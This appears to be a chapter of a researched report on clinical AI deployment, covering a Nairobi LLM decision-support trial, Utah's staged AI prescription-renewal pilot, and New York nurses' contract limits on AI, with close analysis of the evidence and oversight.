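WEMU reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted, and the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult. The adjustment can reverse the direction because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. Kawangware, for example, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. The adjusted estimate is better, but it is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

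None of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, was judged to be related to the tool. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers helped run the trial, published a statement headed *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In it, Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, says the study shows that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". The paper, however, says that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and did not establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

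### Better ratings without fewer failures

Most patients at these clinics recover whatever the officer does. About 60% of those in the trial had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up without treatment. In the first study, rated errors seldom seemed to affect recovery. Without AI Consult, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits, yet only 4.3% of the patients reached by phone still felt unwell. Even if all of those patients had received the wrong treatment, only about 1 treatment error in 13 would have been followed by the patient not recovering.

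The trial was therefore far too small to detect a realistic benefit. The investigators had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If failures instead fell by about an eighth, as treatment errors did in the first study, the rate would drop from 2% to 1.75%. Detecting that would take about 140,000 patients under the trial's own assumptions about statistical power and differences between officers. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, gave WEMU an estimate of 139,000.

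Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. If Njeri had sent the baby home and his cold had cleared up, a trial like this would probably have recorded no treatment failure, even though his heart defect remained undiagnosed.

These explanations assume that care really improved. The ratings may partly reflect better notes, because the system let officers copy the AI's suggestions into the record. In the trial, the concrete measures of care, such as antibiotic use and new diagnoses of high blood pressure, did not improve, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. In the first study, physicians rated a sample of the visits and found a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while ratings of all the visits by OpenAI's own models showed a reduction of 19–22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM may give especially high ratings to notes written under another LLM's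 supervision.

A Nigerian study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), tested this problem more directly. Health workers at two clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinics examined the same patients and assessed both plans without knowing which was which. Other physicians judged some of the cases from the notes alone. The study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry reports that the physicians who read only the notes preferred the plans made with AI, while those who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. Health workers had changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, and laboratory tests did not detect significantly more disease. The tool and clinics were different from those in Nairobi, but the result is a good reason to doubt that higher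 ratings there always meant better care.

There is less evidence that patients failed to benefit because treatment was unavailable, since Penda's clinics have their own pharmacies and laboratories. But only about a fifth of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment, and the trial does not show why.

Two features of the trial could also have hidden a real effect. Penda added no incentives to follow the warnings, although the first study's results had improved after coaching. Some officers in the control group may have used AI Consult during the first study and kept what they had learned.

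### When the alternative is no second opinion

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy OECD countries. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult. She finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong. AI Consult costs about 4 cents per patient in model fees, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with it. Korom and colleagues estimate that it avoids one treatment error in every 14 visits, which would be excellent value for 4 cents a patient even if few of those errors affect recovery.

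The case for the tool depends on how often its advice does harm and whether officers notice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu's team reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda used the earlier version. Physicians found harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of these the advice appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the officer's original notes contained a risk to the patient, which the officer fully corrected after using the tool. These counts do not show whether the benefits outweighed the harm, because they do not account for how serious each case was.

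The findings do show that officers with limited training can fail to catch bad advice, as the less experienced radiologists did in Dratsch's experiment. Officers also often ignored good advice. They made no changes to their notes in 62% of the visits. In the later trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only a fifth. The panel rated 4% as unsafe to some degree.

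Penda's own early audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, an audit of that size would have found about eight cases, and almost never none. The tool or its use may have changed between the two reviews, but the outside reviewers probably also applied a stricter standard. No device regulator reviewed the tool, because Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that the tool was outside its remit. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon and AI researcher who was not involved in the trial, told WEMU that "oversight has to stay active" because even approved AI can cause harm.

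Time also matters in a clinic with few staff. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. At that pace, an officer with a full waiting room would see about a fifth fewer patients. The trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may shrink with practice or when nobody presses officers to resolve every warning. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, who was not involved, hopes AI will eventually widen access by drafting notes or dealing with patients itself, though neither Penda study tested this. Access is also an argument for Utah's prescription renewals without a doctor.

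Poorer clinics might gain more from the tool than Penda's, which already had regular audits and peer review, but they would also find it harder to run. Penda has had electronic records since 2017 and employs staff to coach officers and monitor the warnings. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, an iAfrica report on software that helps community health workers assess fevers, describes shortages of supplies, poor connectivity, underperforming devices and gaps in supervision. In the pilot's first four months, the workers could not see the AI's interpretation. The next phase will test whether seeing it improves their decisions.

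## Utah's AI prescription renewals: removing the doctor in stages

In Utah, patients with long-term conditions can ask an AI system to renew a prescription that a licensed clinician wrote earlier. Doctronic, a New York company that also runs an online doctor service, built the system. State law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. However, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive rules for companies that want to test AI, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. The company began renewing prescriptions in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

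At first, a physician checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. The plan is to withdraw that check in stages until the software works mostly alone, so the state has to decide how much evidence to require before each stage.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Patients prove their identity through an outside service, then photograph their pill bottle or an old label. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, the software matches the label to the patient and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national record of what pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

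A chatbot then asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, recent illnesses, other medicines and whether the patient has had any blood tests the treatment requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot prescribe a new medicine or change a dose. It refers doubtful cases to a physician, and patients can ask for one at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it back for a physician to check.

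A renewal costs $4. If the AI does not clear a request, the patient can have a free video visit with a physician, according to Medical Economics (2026). The list of about 190 medicines includes birth control and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes injections and controlled substances, such as addictive painkillers.

### The three phases

The agreement sets out how physicians' review shrinks.

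| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Oversight moves from a human in the loop in phase one to a human on the loop in phase two. In phase three, no clinician looks at most renewals except the pharmacist who fills them.

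Published accounts disagree on how to count the 250. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the AI handles that class alone. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, puts the threshold at the first 250 patients, as does the agreement. The difference matters most for the riskier medicines. The agreement lists more than 30 medicines for the heart and blood pressure but only four blood thinners. If the 250 covers patients across all classes, physicians might review only a few blood thinner renewals before the software starts issuing them without review.

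Phase two is also uncertain. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it gives no figure that the company must reach before moving to the next phase. NHS England was similarly vague when it advised hospitals to let DERM discharge patients on its own once the hospitals had "local confidence".

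The pilot was still in phase one in October 2026, although Doctronic had expected in July to move to fully automated renewals soon. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, stated that month that a physician had to approve every renewal. By then the AI had probably handled more than 250 patients, so the state is either counting each class separately or has kept physicians in place longer than the agreement required.

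### What the company's 97% means

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the AI held a request back, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and thought it too cautious in the other 31%. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

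| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information | 65 |
| Second physician also disagreed with the AI | about 22 |
| AI held the request back | 280 |
| Physician agreed | 193 |
| Physician thought the AI overly cautious | 87 |

Doctronic says its system agrees with doctors 97% of the time. That figure counts a renewal as agreed if either the first or the second physician approved it. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The 91% is a fairer measure of how often a physician agrees with the AI.

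The second physicians sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so some of the first physicians' doubts may have been excessive. But they rejected the other third, a much higher rate than the 9% of recommendations that first physicians had questioned. Many of the disputed renewals were therefore probably questionable, rather than flagged only because the first reviewer was too strict.

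Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, at most about a quarter, so the 72% must be a share of a smaller number of requests. If the AI recommended renewal at the same rate throughout, 600 renewals would correspond to about 830 requests that reached a recommendation. Roughly 1,500 others would have ended earlier, perhaps because the medicine was not on the list, an identity check failed or the patient gave up.

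In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Fewer than 600 renewals were completed, so if all 13 were among them, the rate was more than 2%. In phase one, physicians can stop such a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, they would find it afterwards, and in phase three they would probably never see it.

Doctronic's own physicians produced the agreement figures. The state has since asked 10 volunteer clinicians to review the results independently. About three months into the pilot, the state reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. It also reported that the company had rated the AI's disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside security testers found ways the system might be deliberately misused, though the state judged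 that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians often found it overly cautious. This change would help patients whom the system now holds back needlessly. But it could also lead the system to approve more renewals that a physician would have stopped, and reviews of the old version would be weak evidence about the new one.

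### How much 250 reviews can rule out

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, that record is still reasonably compatible with a serious error rate as high as about 1.2%. If the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of renewals, the chance of finding none in *n* independent reviews is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% for 250 reviews and solving for *p* gives the 1.2% figure. When the number of reviews is large, dividing 3 by that number gives nearly the same result.

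| Reviews with no serious error | Upper 95% bound on the error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Even if physicians find no serious errors in either review phase, the state will not be able to rule out a rate of one serious error in about 420 renewals. If physicians check only 10% of phase two, as Fierce Healthcare reports, they will have reviewed about 350 renewals, and the upper bound will be 0.85%, or about one in 120. The true rate may be far below these bounds, but a clean record over so few renewals cannot show that.

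The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error, which is optimistic because clinicians miss many of the errors that researchers plant. If Doctronic's physicians catch half of the serious errors, the bound after 250 clean reviews doubles to 2.4%.

A bound for a whole group of medicines also does not apply to each medicine in it. If physicians review 250 renewals in the heart and blood pressure group, they will see an average of about seven per medicine. Most of the renewals would be for common medicines, and physicians might not see any for a rarely used one.

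At the volume reported up to September, the monthly samples in phase three would add little evidence. The system renewed fewer than 70 prescriptions a month, so a 5–10% sample would contain between three and seven. If it renewed 10,000 a month, physicians would review 500 to 1,000 of them, and the total would soon exceed the number reviewed in the first two phases.

### What the reviewer cannot see

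Even perfect agreement with physicians would not establish that the renewals were safe. The physicians judged them using information the AI had gathered, so both could be wrong for the same reason. For example, a patient who takes metformin for diabetes might have failing kidneys but no symptoms. If the patient tells the chatbot that nothing has changed, the AI could recommend renewal, and the physician, reading the same answers, could agree. A recent blood test would have led both to stop the renewal.

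An article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, cited by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes, and noted that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The chatbot asks patients whether they have had their tests, but they may not know what the results mean for their medicine.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It accepted that a full medical record supports a better decision than a list of dispensed medicines, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have. But it recommended against requiring access to records. Instead, Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and would note the reasons of those who declined.

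One of their reasons was that the list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the list, which includes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and a combination of sacubitril and valsartan for heart failure. Both need blood tests for safe use, according to Nonalgorithmic. Under the memorandum's own proposals, patients taking the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone should have a recent blood test on file.

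Judging the AI by its agreement with physicians can also make it look worse than it is. A physician may ask for more information about a renewal that would have been harmless, and two careful physicians may disagree about the same patient. A better test would follow patients and compare their emergency visits, bleeding, blood pressure and missed doses with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. The state plans to track some outcomes, but it has left most measures of benefit to the later phases. Until then, it relies on people to notice and report harm.

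Doctronic has also cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors. The AI and the clinician gave the same top diagnosis in only 81% of cases, so many of the matching plans must have followed different diagnoses. Treating a new complaint in urgent care is also a different task from judging whether someone should stay on a medicine for another three months.

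### The call for a halt

In April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that every renewal needs a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners, for example, can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months.

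The AMA has similar objections and says renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Its chief executive, John Whyte, called the pilot the start of a "slippery slope" that could lead to AI ordering diagnostic tests, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). Oskowitz has openly described a future in which Doctronic orders tests and interprets the results, which makes this slippery-slope argument stronger than many. Whether that future would be bad depends on the evidence at each step. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

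Some objections concern what patients leave out. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, points out in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician then works out whether the medicine caused it. Doctronic's chatbot asks about side effects, probably more consistently than a busy doctor does, but it still relies on the patient to recognise that a symptom is worth reporting.

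KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused to suspend the pilot mainly because a physician reviews every decision in phase one. This is a good reason for now, but it will no longer apply once phase two begins. Officials also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions, but did not disclose the reviewers' overall conclusions.

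The state has since made some concessions, including removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The May memorandum proposed that Doctronic ask patients who take blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal and require a physician visit at about 90 days. The AI office and the licensing board have also set up a joint working group.

It is unclear whether the pilot also needs permission from the FDA. In the United States, the federal government regulates medical devices and the states regulate medical professionals. Doctronic treats its AI as practising medicine, which would put it under state control, but some experts think it falls under the FDA's authority. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the agency, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026). Another version of the AP story,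 *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

Utah is therefore acting largely alone. IDx-DR's maker completed its trial before the FDA authorised the system, whereas Doctronic is gathering its main safety evidence while treating paying patients.

The company carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. However, the company's terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. An August article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. By contrast, IDx-DR's maker accepted liability for its system by contract.

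### Patients who run out of medicine

Supporters of the pilot argue that critics compare it with a careful doctor whom many patients cannot see. *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency physician's article for MS NOW, describes a woman in her sixties who came to the hospital at 11 p.m. because she had run out of blood pressure tablets days earlier. She could not see her own doctor for weeks, and nobody would approve the prescription by phone. She waited four hours for a medicine she had taken successfully for five years.

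Many people in Utah could end up in the same position. About 22% of adults there have no primary care provider, according to a 2023 estimate in the state's memorandum, and all but five counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The shortage may get worse. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at the hospital group Intermountain Health says up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035.

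The state also argues that ordinary renewals are less careful than the licensing board implies. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a long queue of requests with little review of recent tests. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But the officials acknowledge that these comparisons are not a complete defence, since a pharmacist at least talks to the patient and may know them. Emergency refills can also help someone who has run out of medication, without any AI.

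Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. A renewal service could not prevent most of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including for people who cannot afford the medicine. Other patients forget their tablets or stop because of side effects.

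Whether the pilot does more good than harm depends on what its users would otherwise have done. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of people who run out of their medicine come to serious harm, and that automated renewal seriously harms 0.2% of its users in ways that a doctor's check would have prevented. If 200 of 1,000 users would otherwise have run out, the service prevents two cases of serious harm and causes two. It does more good than harm only if more than 200 would have run out. The state could estimate how many would have done so by asking each user how they would have renewed without the service. Its officials acknowledge that they do not yet know what kind of patients choose it.

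The emergency physician accepts that the shortage is real but opposes the pilot, seeing the relationship with a doctor as part of the treatment and automation as a way of giving up on repairing that relationship. This is a reasonable view of what the health system should aim for, but it offers little to a patient whose tablets run out this week unless doctors also become easier to reach.

### Insulin, heart disease and acne

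UpDoc, a tool for adjusting insulin doses, gives AI a different share of the decision. Clinicians decide in advance how far the software may change the dose. Adjusting insulin is riskier than renewing a prescription for most tablets, but these limits cap the size of a mistake without adding to the clinician's work on each dose. They do need updating when the patient's condition changes. Doctronic's system never changes a dose, but once phase two begins it will decide without a clinician whether treatment should continue.

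The federal health research agency, ARPA-H, has started a programme called Advocate to build AI agents that help manage cardiovascular disease, Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare. This is more ambitious than renewing prescriptions. Managing heart failure, for example, can involve starting drugs, changing doses and responding to test results, all of which Doctronic's agreement rules out.

Utah has also allowed an AI to write first-time prescriptions. Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering them for mild and moderate acne on 5 October 2026. Patients scan their face with a phone and enter their medical history, and the software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, and the next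 400 patients' prescriptions in weekly checks afterwards. From then on, a physician will check at least 10% each month.

If the AI made no serious errors in 100 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. With none in all 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. Those limits are looser than Doctronic's, and choosing a first treatment takes more judgement than continuing an old one. But the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so the state can reasonably accept weaker evidence than it should for blood thinners. Nolla also met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

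## The New York nurses' contract and the case against replacing staff

On 12 January 2026, about 15,000 nurses walked out of hospitals run by Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian, three private systems in New York City. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), called it the longest and largest nurses' strike in the city's history. The nurses wanted better pay, staffing and protection from violence, as well as limits on AI. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified new three-year contracts on 11 February, according to Fortune (2026). Those at NewYork-Presbyterian held out for another ten days.

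Clinicians can catch a tool's errors only if hospitals still employ enough of them. The striking nurses wanted a say in how hospitals use AI partly because they feared losing their jobs to it.

### Permission to overrule the software

Under the tentative Montefiore agreement, which Gothamist saw, nurses may use their clinical judgement to override AI decisions about patient care. Mount Sinai agreed that AI would support nurses, and agreed to notify the union before introducing technology that affects their practice, according to a union fact sheet that Gothamist also saw. NewYork-Presbyterian's contract also limits the use of AI, according to the union's summary in HealthDay's *Final Group of Striking Nurses Returns to Work in New York* (2026).

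Unions elsewhere have won stronger terms. The union at Mission Hospital in North Carolina told Healthcare Brew that the hospital cannot use AI without the union's approval (*Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*). Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn must consult nurses before it fully introduces new technology.

| Hospital | Reported term | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Montefiore | Nurses may override AI's patient care decisions | Whether the hospital keeps a nurse to do so |
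| Mount Sinai | AI supports nurses, and the union gets notice | Whether the hospital can proceed over the union's objection |
| Maimonides | Hospital consults nurses first | Who decides if they disagree |
| Mission | No AI without the union's approval | What evidence should earn approval |

The right to override would have strengthened Adam Hart's position when his supervisor in Nevada told him to follow the sepsis protocol for a dialysis patient. In a 2024 survey of 2,300 members of National Nurses United, NYSNA's parent union, 29% of respondents said they could not override the AI with their own judgement. The union was already campaigning on the issue, so its survey is poor evidence of how common the problem is in American hospitals.

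Consultation can also work as a small local trial. When Maimonides wanted to use an AI-powered thermometer, nurses tested it first. According to NYSNA, the device gave the same temperature for 30 intensive care patients, but ordinary thermometers showed that several had high fevers. The union has an interest in telling this story, but the test was simple and the fault would have been dangerous.

Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian's Brooklyn Methodist Hospital have since won contract provisions to protect their clinical judgement, NYSNA reports. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital have also won AI protections in their contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

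### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

On 28 May, less than four months after the strike there ended, Montefiore told 12 utilisation review nurses that it would eliminate their positions. These nurses read patients' records and explain to insurers why they should pay for the care a doctor has ordered. If an insurer refuses, the nurses write the appeal.

Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, had worked at Montefiore for 39 years. She told Prism (2026) that after the strike she had to start using a tool from the health data company Datavant that speeds up sending patients' information to insurers. The nurses thought it was meant to help with the strike backlog. When the number of cases returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it, and a few months later the nurses lost their jobs. Shuler writes in a Bronx Times opinion piece, *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that's not good for patients*,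 that two doctors and AI software replaced the nurses.

Montefiore calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". In the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026), its spokesperson described the technology as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". One nurse said management had told them that Datavant's software was not AI, although the company's website calls it an AI platform. Whether it is called AI makes little difference to the nurses if it does their work.

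In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), a member of the union's executive committee says the layoffs violate the contract. The reported terms give that claim little support. A right to override an AI's decisions protects only nurses who still have the job of reviewing them. If the software only processes paperwork, as Montefiore says, it may not make any patient care decisions to override. A city council member at the same event accused the hospital of failing to discuss its plans meaningfully, so the stronger complaint may be about consultation.

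The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), which is hostile to the union's leaders, concludes that the contract has "no meaningful measures". That is too harsh a judgement of the override clause, which could protect patients on a ward, but it is more accurate about job losses.

Staffing clauses may protect ward nurses better than AI clauses do, because anyone can count the nurses on a shift. In 2026 a court upheld a $275,000 award against NewYork-Presbyterian for understaffing (Human Resources Director, *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian*, 2026). It would be much harder to prove that a hospital had broken a promise to use AI "to support nurses". But nurse-to-patient ratios would not have helped Shuler's department, whose nurses worked on insurance cases and had no ward patients.

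### What the nurses' and doctors' organisations want

National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, accepts technology that complements nurses' skills, but holds that the hands-on work of caring for people "cannot and should not ever be automated". NYSNA wants developers and employers to prove that AI tools are "safe, effective, and equitable" before hospitals use them. A developer could in principle supply that proof, but no evidence could satisfy National Nurses United's rule against automating hands-on care.

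The demand for proof is reasonable, since hundreds of hospitals switched on Epic's first sepsis model years before outside researchers showed how many cases it missed. But complete proof before any use is impossible, because researchers can only learn how a tool affects patients by using it in their care. Running the tool with its output hidden from clinicians, then testing it in a controlled trial, would meet most of the demand. The same standard should apply to the alternative of leaving a ward short of nurses, which hospitals have not proved safe either.

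The American Nurses Association, a professional body, takes a more accommodating position. It gathered nursing leaders from practice, education, research, regulation and industry on 22 April 2026 and later published their consensus (American Nurses Association, 2026). It lists risks including overreliance on AI, unclear liability, bias and extra mental work from badly introduced tools. It calls for guardrails written by nurses, a practical handbook, better AI training and stronger regulation. These measures assume that hospitals will keep using AI, and none would hold a tool back until its developer had proved it safe.

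According to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), the policies the AMA adopted in June 2026 follow the principle that AI should assist and not decide autonomously. Applied to every tool, this would rule out IDx-DR, which is useful because no clinician has to read the eye photographs. The AMA also opposes letting AI replace a physician's review when insurers decide what to cover, and wants audits whenever such a tool changes significantly. That would not have saved the Montefiore nurses' jobs, because they worked for the hospital, not the insurers, in coverage disputes.

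In August, the AMA published a more flexible statement, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It names five lasting responsibilities: human connection, clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology, and preparing future physicians. The AMA says its objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Some work could move to other staff, patients or technology, and physicians would play a central part in deciding what moves. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it gives doctors considerable influence over a decision that affects their own interests.

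### Reasons to keep a person

Nurses notice things that never reach the record, such as a patient's skin tone, demeanour and the smell of their breath, which are examples from National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care*. The CONCERN trial supports the general point, but in that trial software passed on the nurses' worries, so it is a reason to combine nurses with AI rather than keep AI away.

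This argument applies less to utilisation review, where nurses work from charts. Shuler says most of her patients had complex conditions that "don't fit a template", and she argues that software will drop the difficult appeals. She also says no independent published evidence shows that such software matches an experienced nurse. That is a fair challenge to Montefiore, though she gives no figures for how often the nurses won their appeals.

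Much care is also physical or emotional. Someone has to wash a patient, hold a frightened person's hand, or persuade a man who wants to go home that he needs another night in hospital. Companies are trying to automate some of the persuasion. Xoltar, an Israeli start-up, is working with the Mayo Clinic on an avatar that teaches patients to manage chronic pain. Roschelle Fritz, a nursing researcher, told Euronews that very sick people account for most health care, and that it is unclear whether chatbots suit them. Nursing experts think such programmes may work for healthier patients who already take an active part in their care.

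Patients' need for touch and comfort is a strong reason to keep nurses at the bedside. It is also a reason to automate paperwork, provided that nurses can spend the saved time with patients.

Someone must also answer for a decision that goes wrong. The AMA says patients will continue to rely on physicians for this, but a company can also accept responsibility, as IDx-DR's maker did. National Nurses United fears that nurses could lose their licences over a model's mistakes. That would be unjust if a hospital had them oversee the model but gave them no time to check its output or no authority to reject it, because they could not have prevented the error.

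Hospitals also need people when the machines stop working. Cathy Kennedy, a president of National Nurses United, asked in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), "When the lights go out, who's going to be there for you?" Mission Hospital was settling its contract in 2024 when Hurricane Helene cut its power for several days, and staff had to rely on generators and paper charts.

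One of the best arguments for limiting staff cuts is that a smaller staff can't do all the work when the tool fails. This argument doesn't depend on whether using AI erodes clinicians' skills, which is unsettled. Suppose a tool lets four nurses do the work of six. If it fails, the four can do only two-thirds of the work, even if their skills are as good as ever. A hospital could keep reserve staff for such days, but paying them would use up part of the savings.

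### What patients tell a machine

Many patients want to deal with a person. A University of Edinburgh study found that patients could be less likely to disclose sensitive matters, such as past drug abuse, if they knew AI was processing the consultation. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports this finding in connection with AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes. About 40% of British GPs reportedly use them.

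If patients do hold back, the problem affects AI that supplements a doctor as well as AI that replaces one, because an AI scribe works with the doctor in the room. A patient who hides heavy drinking from the scribe also hides it from the doctor, who may then prescribe something dangerous. However, patients may behave differently in a real consultation than they expect to, and a patient might also tell a machine something they were ashamed to tell their doctor.

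Henrietta Hughes, a GP who worked on British proposals for regulating medical AI, says many of her patients are comfortable with AI in the consultation. Others tell her they don't want to talk to a robot, which she says "is also fine". Some patients' preference for people is a good reason to offer every patient a person, but it doesn't justify denying AI to patients who would choose it, particularly if they would otherwise wait months. For patients to have a real choice, hospitals also need to keep the staff who would see them without AI. Otherwise, those who decline it may wait much longer.

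### The work that nobody has time for

The US government expects more than 190,000 openings for nurses each year through 2032. This figure doesn't measure the shortage, because many openings will come from retirements and hospitals will fill some of them. Still, by one estimate, more than 100,000 nurses left the workforce during the COVID-19 pandemic. A campaign against replacing staff with AI does little to help a ward that cannot recruit nurses.

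Some tasks also suit software better because they are hard to fit into a nurse's working day. At the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, staff must make hundreds of calls a week to prepare patients for surgery. They ask about medicines, heart conditions and sleep apnoea, any of which could make the anaesthetic dangerous. Many patients answer the phone only in the evening. The hospital now uses an AI assistant from the company Qventus to contact patients, collect records and summarise them for staff. If nobody would otherwise reach the patient, the assistant could be valuable even if it handles the conversation less well than a nurse would.

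Professional self-interest is another reason to be cautious about the objections. Unions exist partly to protect their members' jobs, and the AMA represents people whose income depends on work that AI might take over. That does not make their arguments wrong, and hospitals and software companies have at least as much money at stake. Nurses can also see failures that managers and developers cannot. Supporters of a position should be able to name evidence that would change their minds. NYSNA's demand for proof meets this standard, unlike the claim that AI should never do a nurse's hands-on work.

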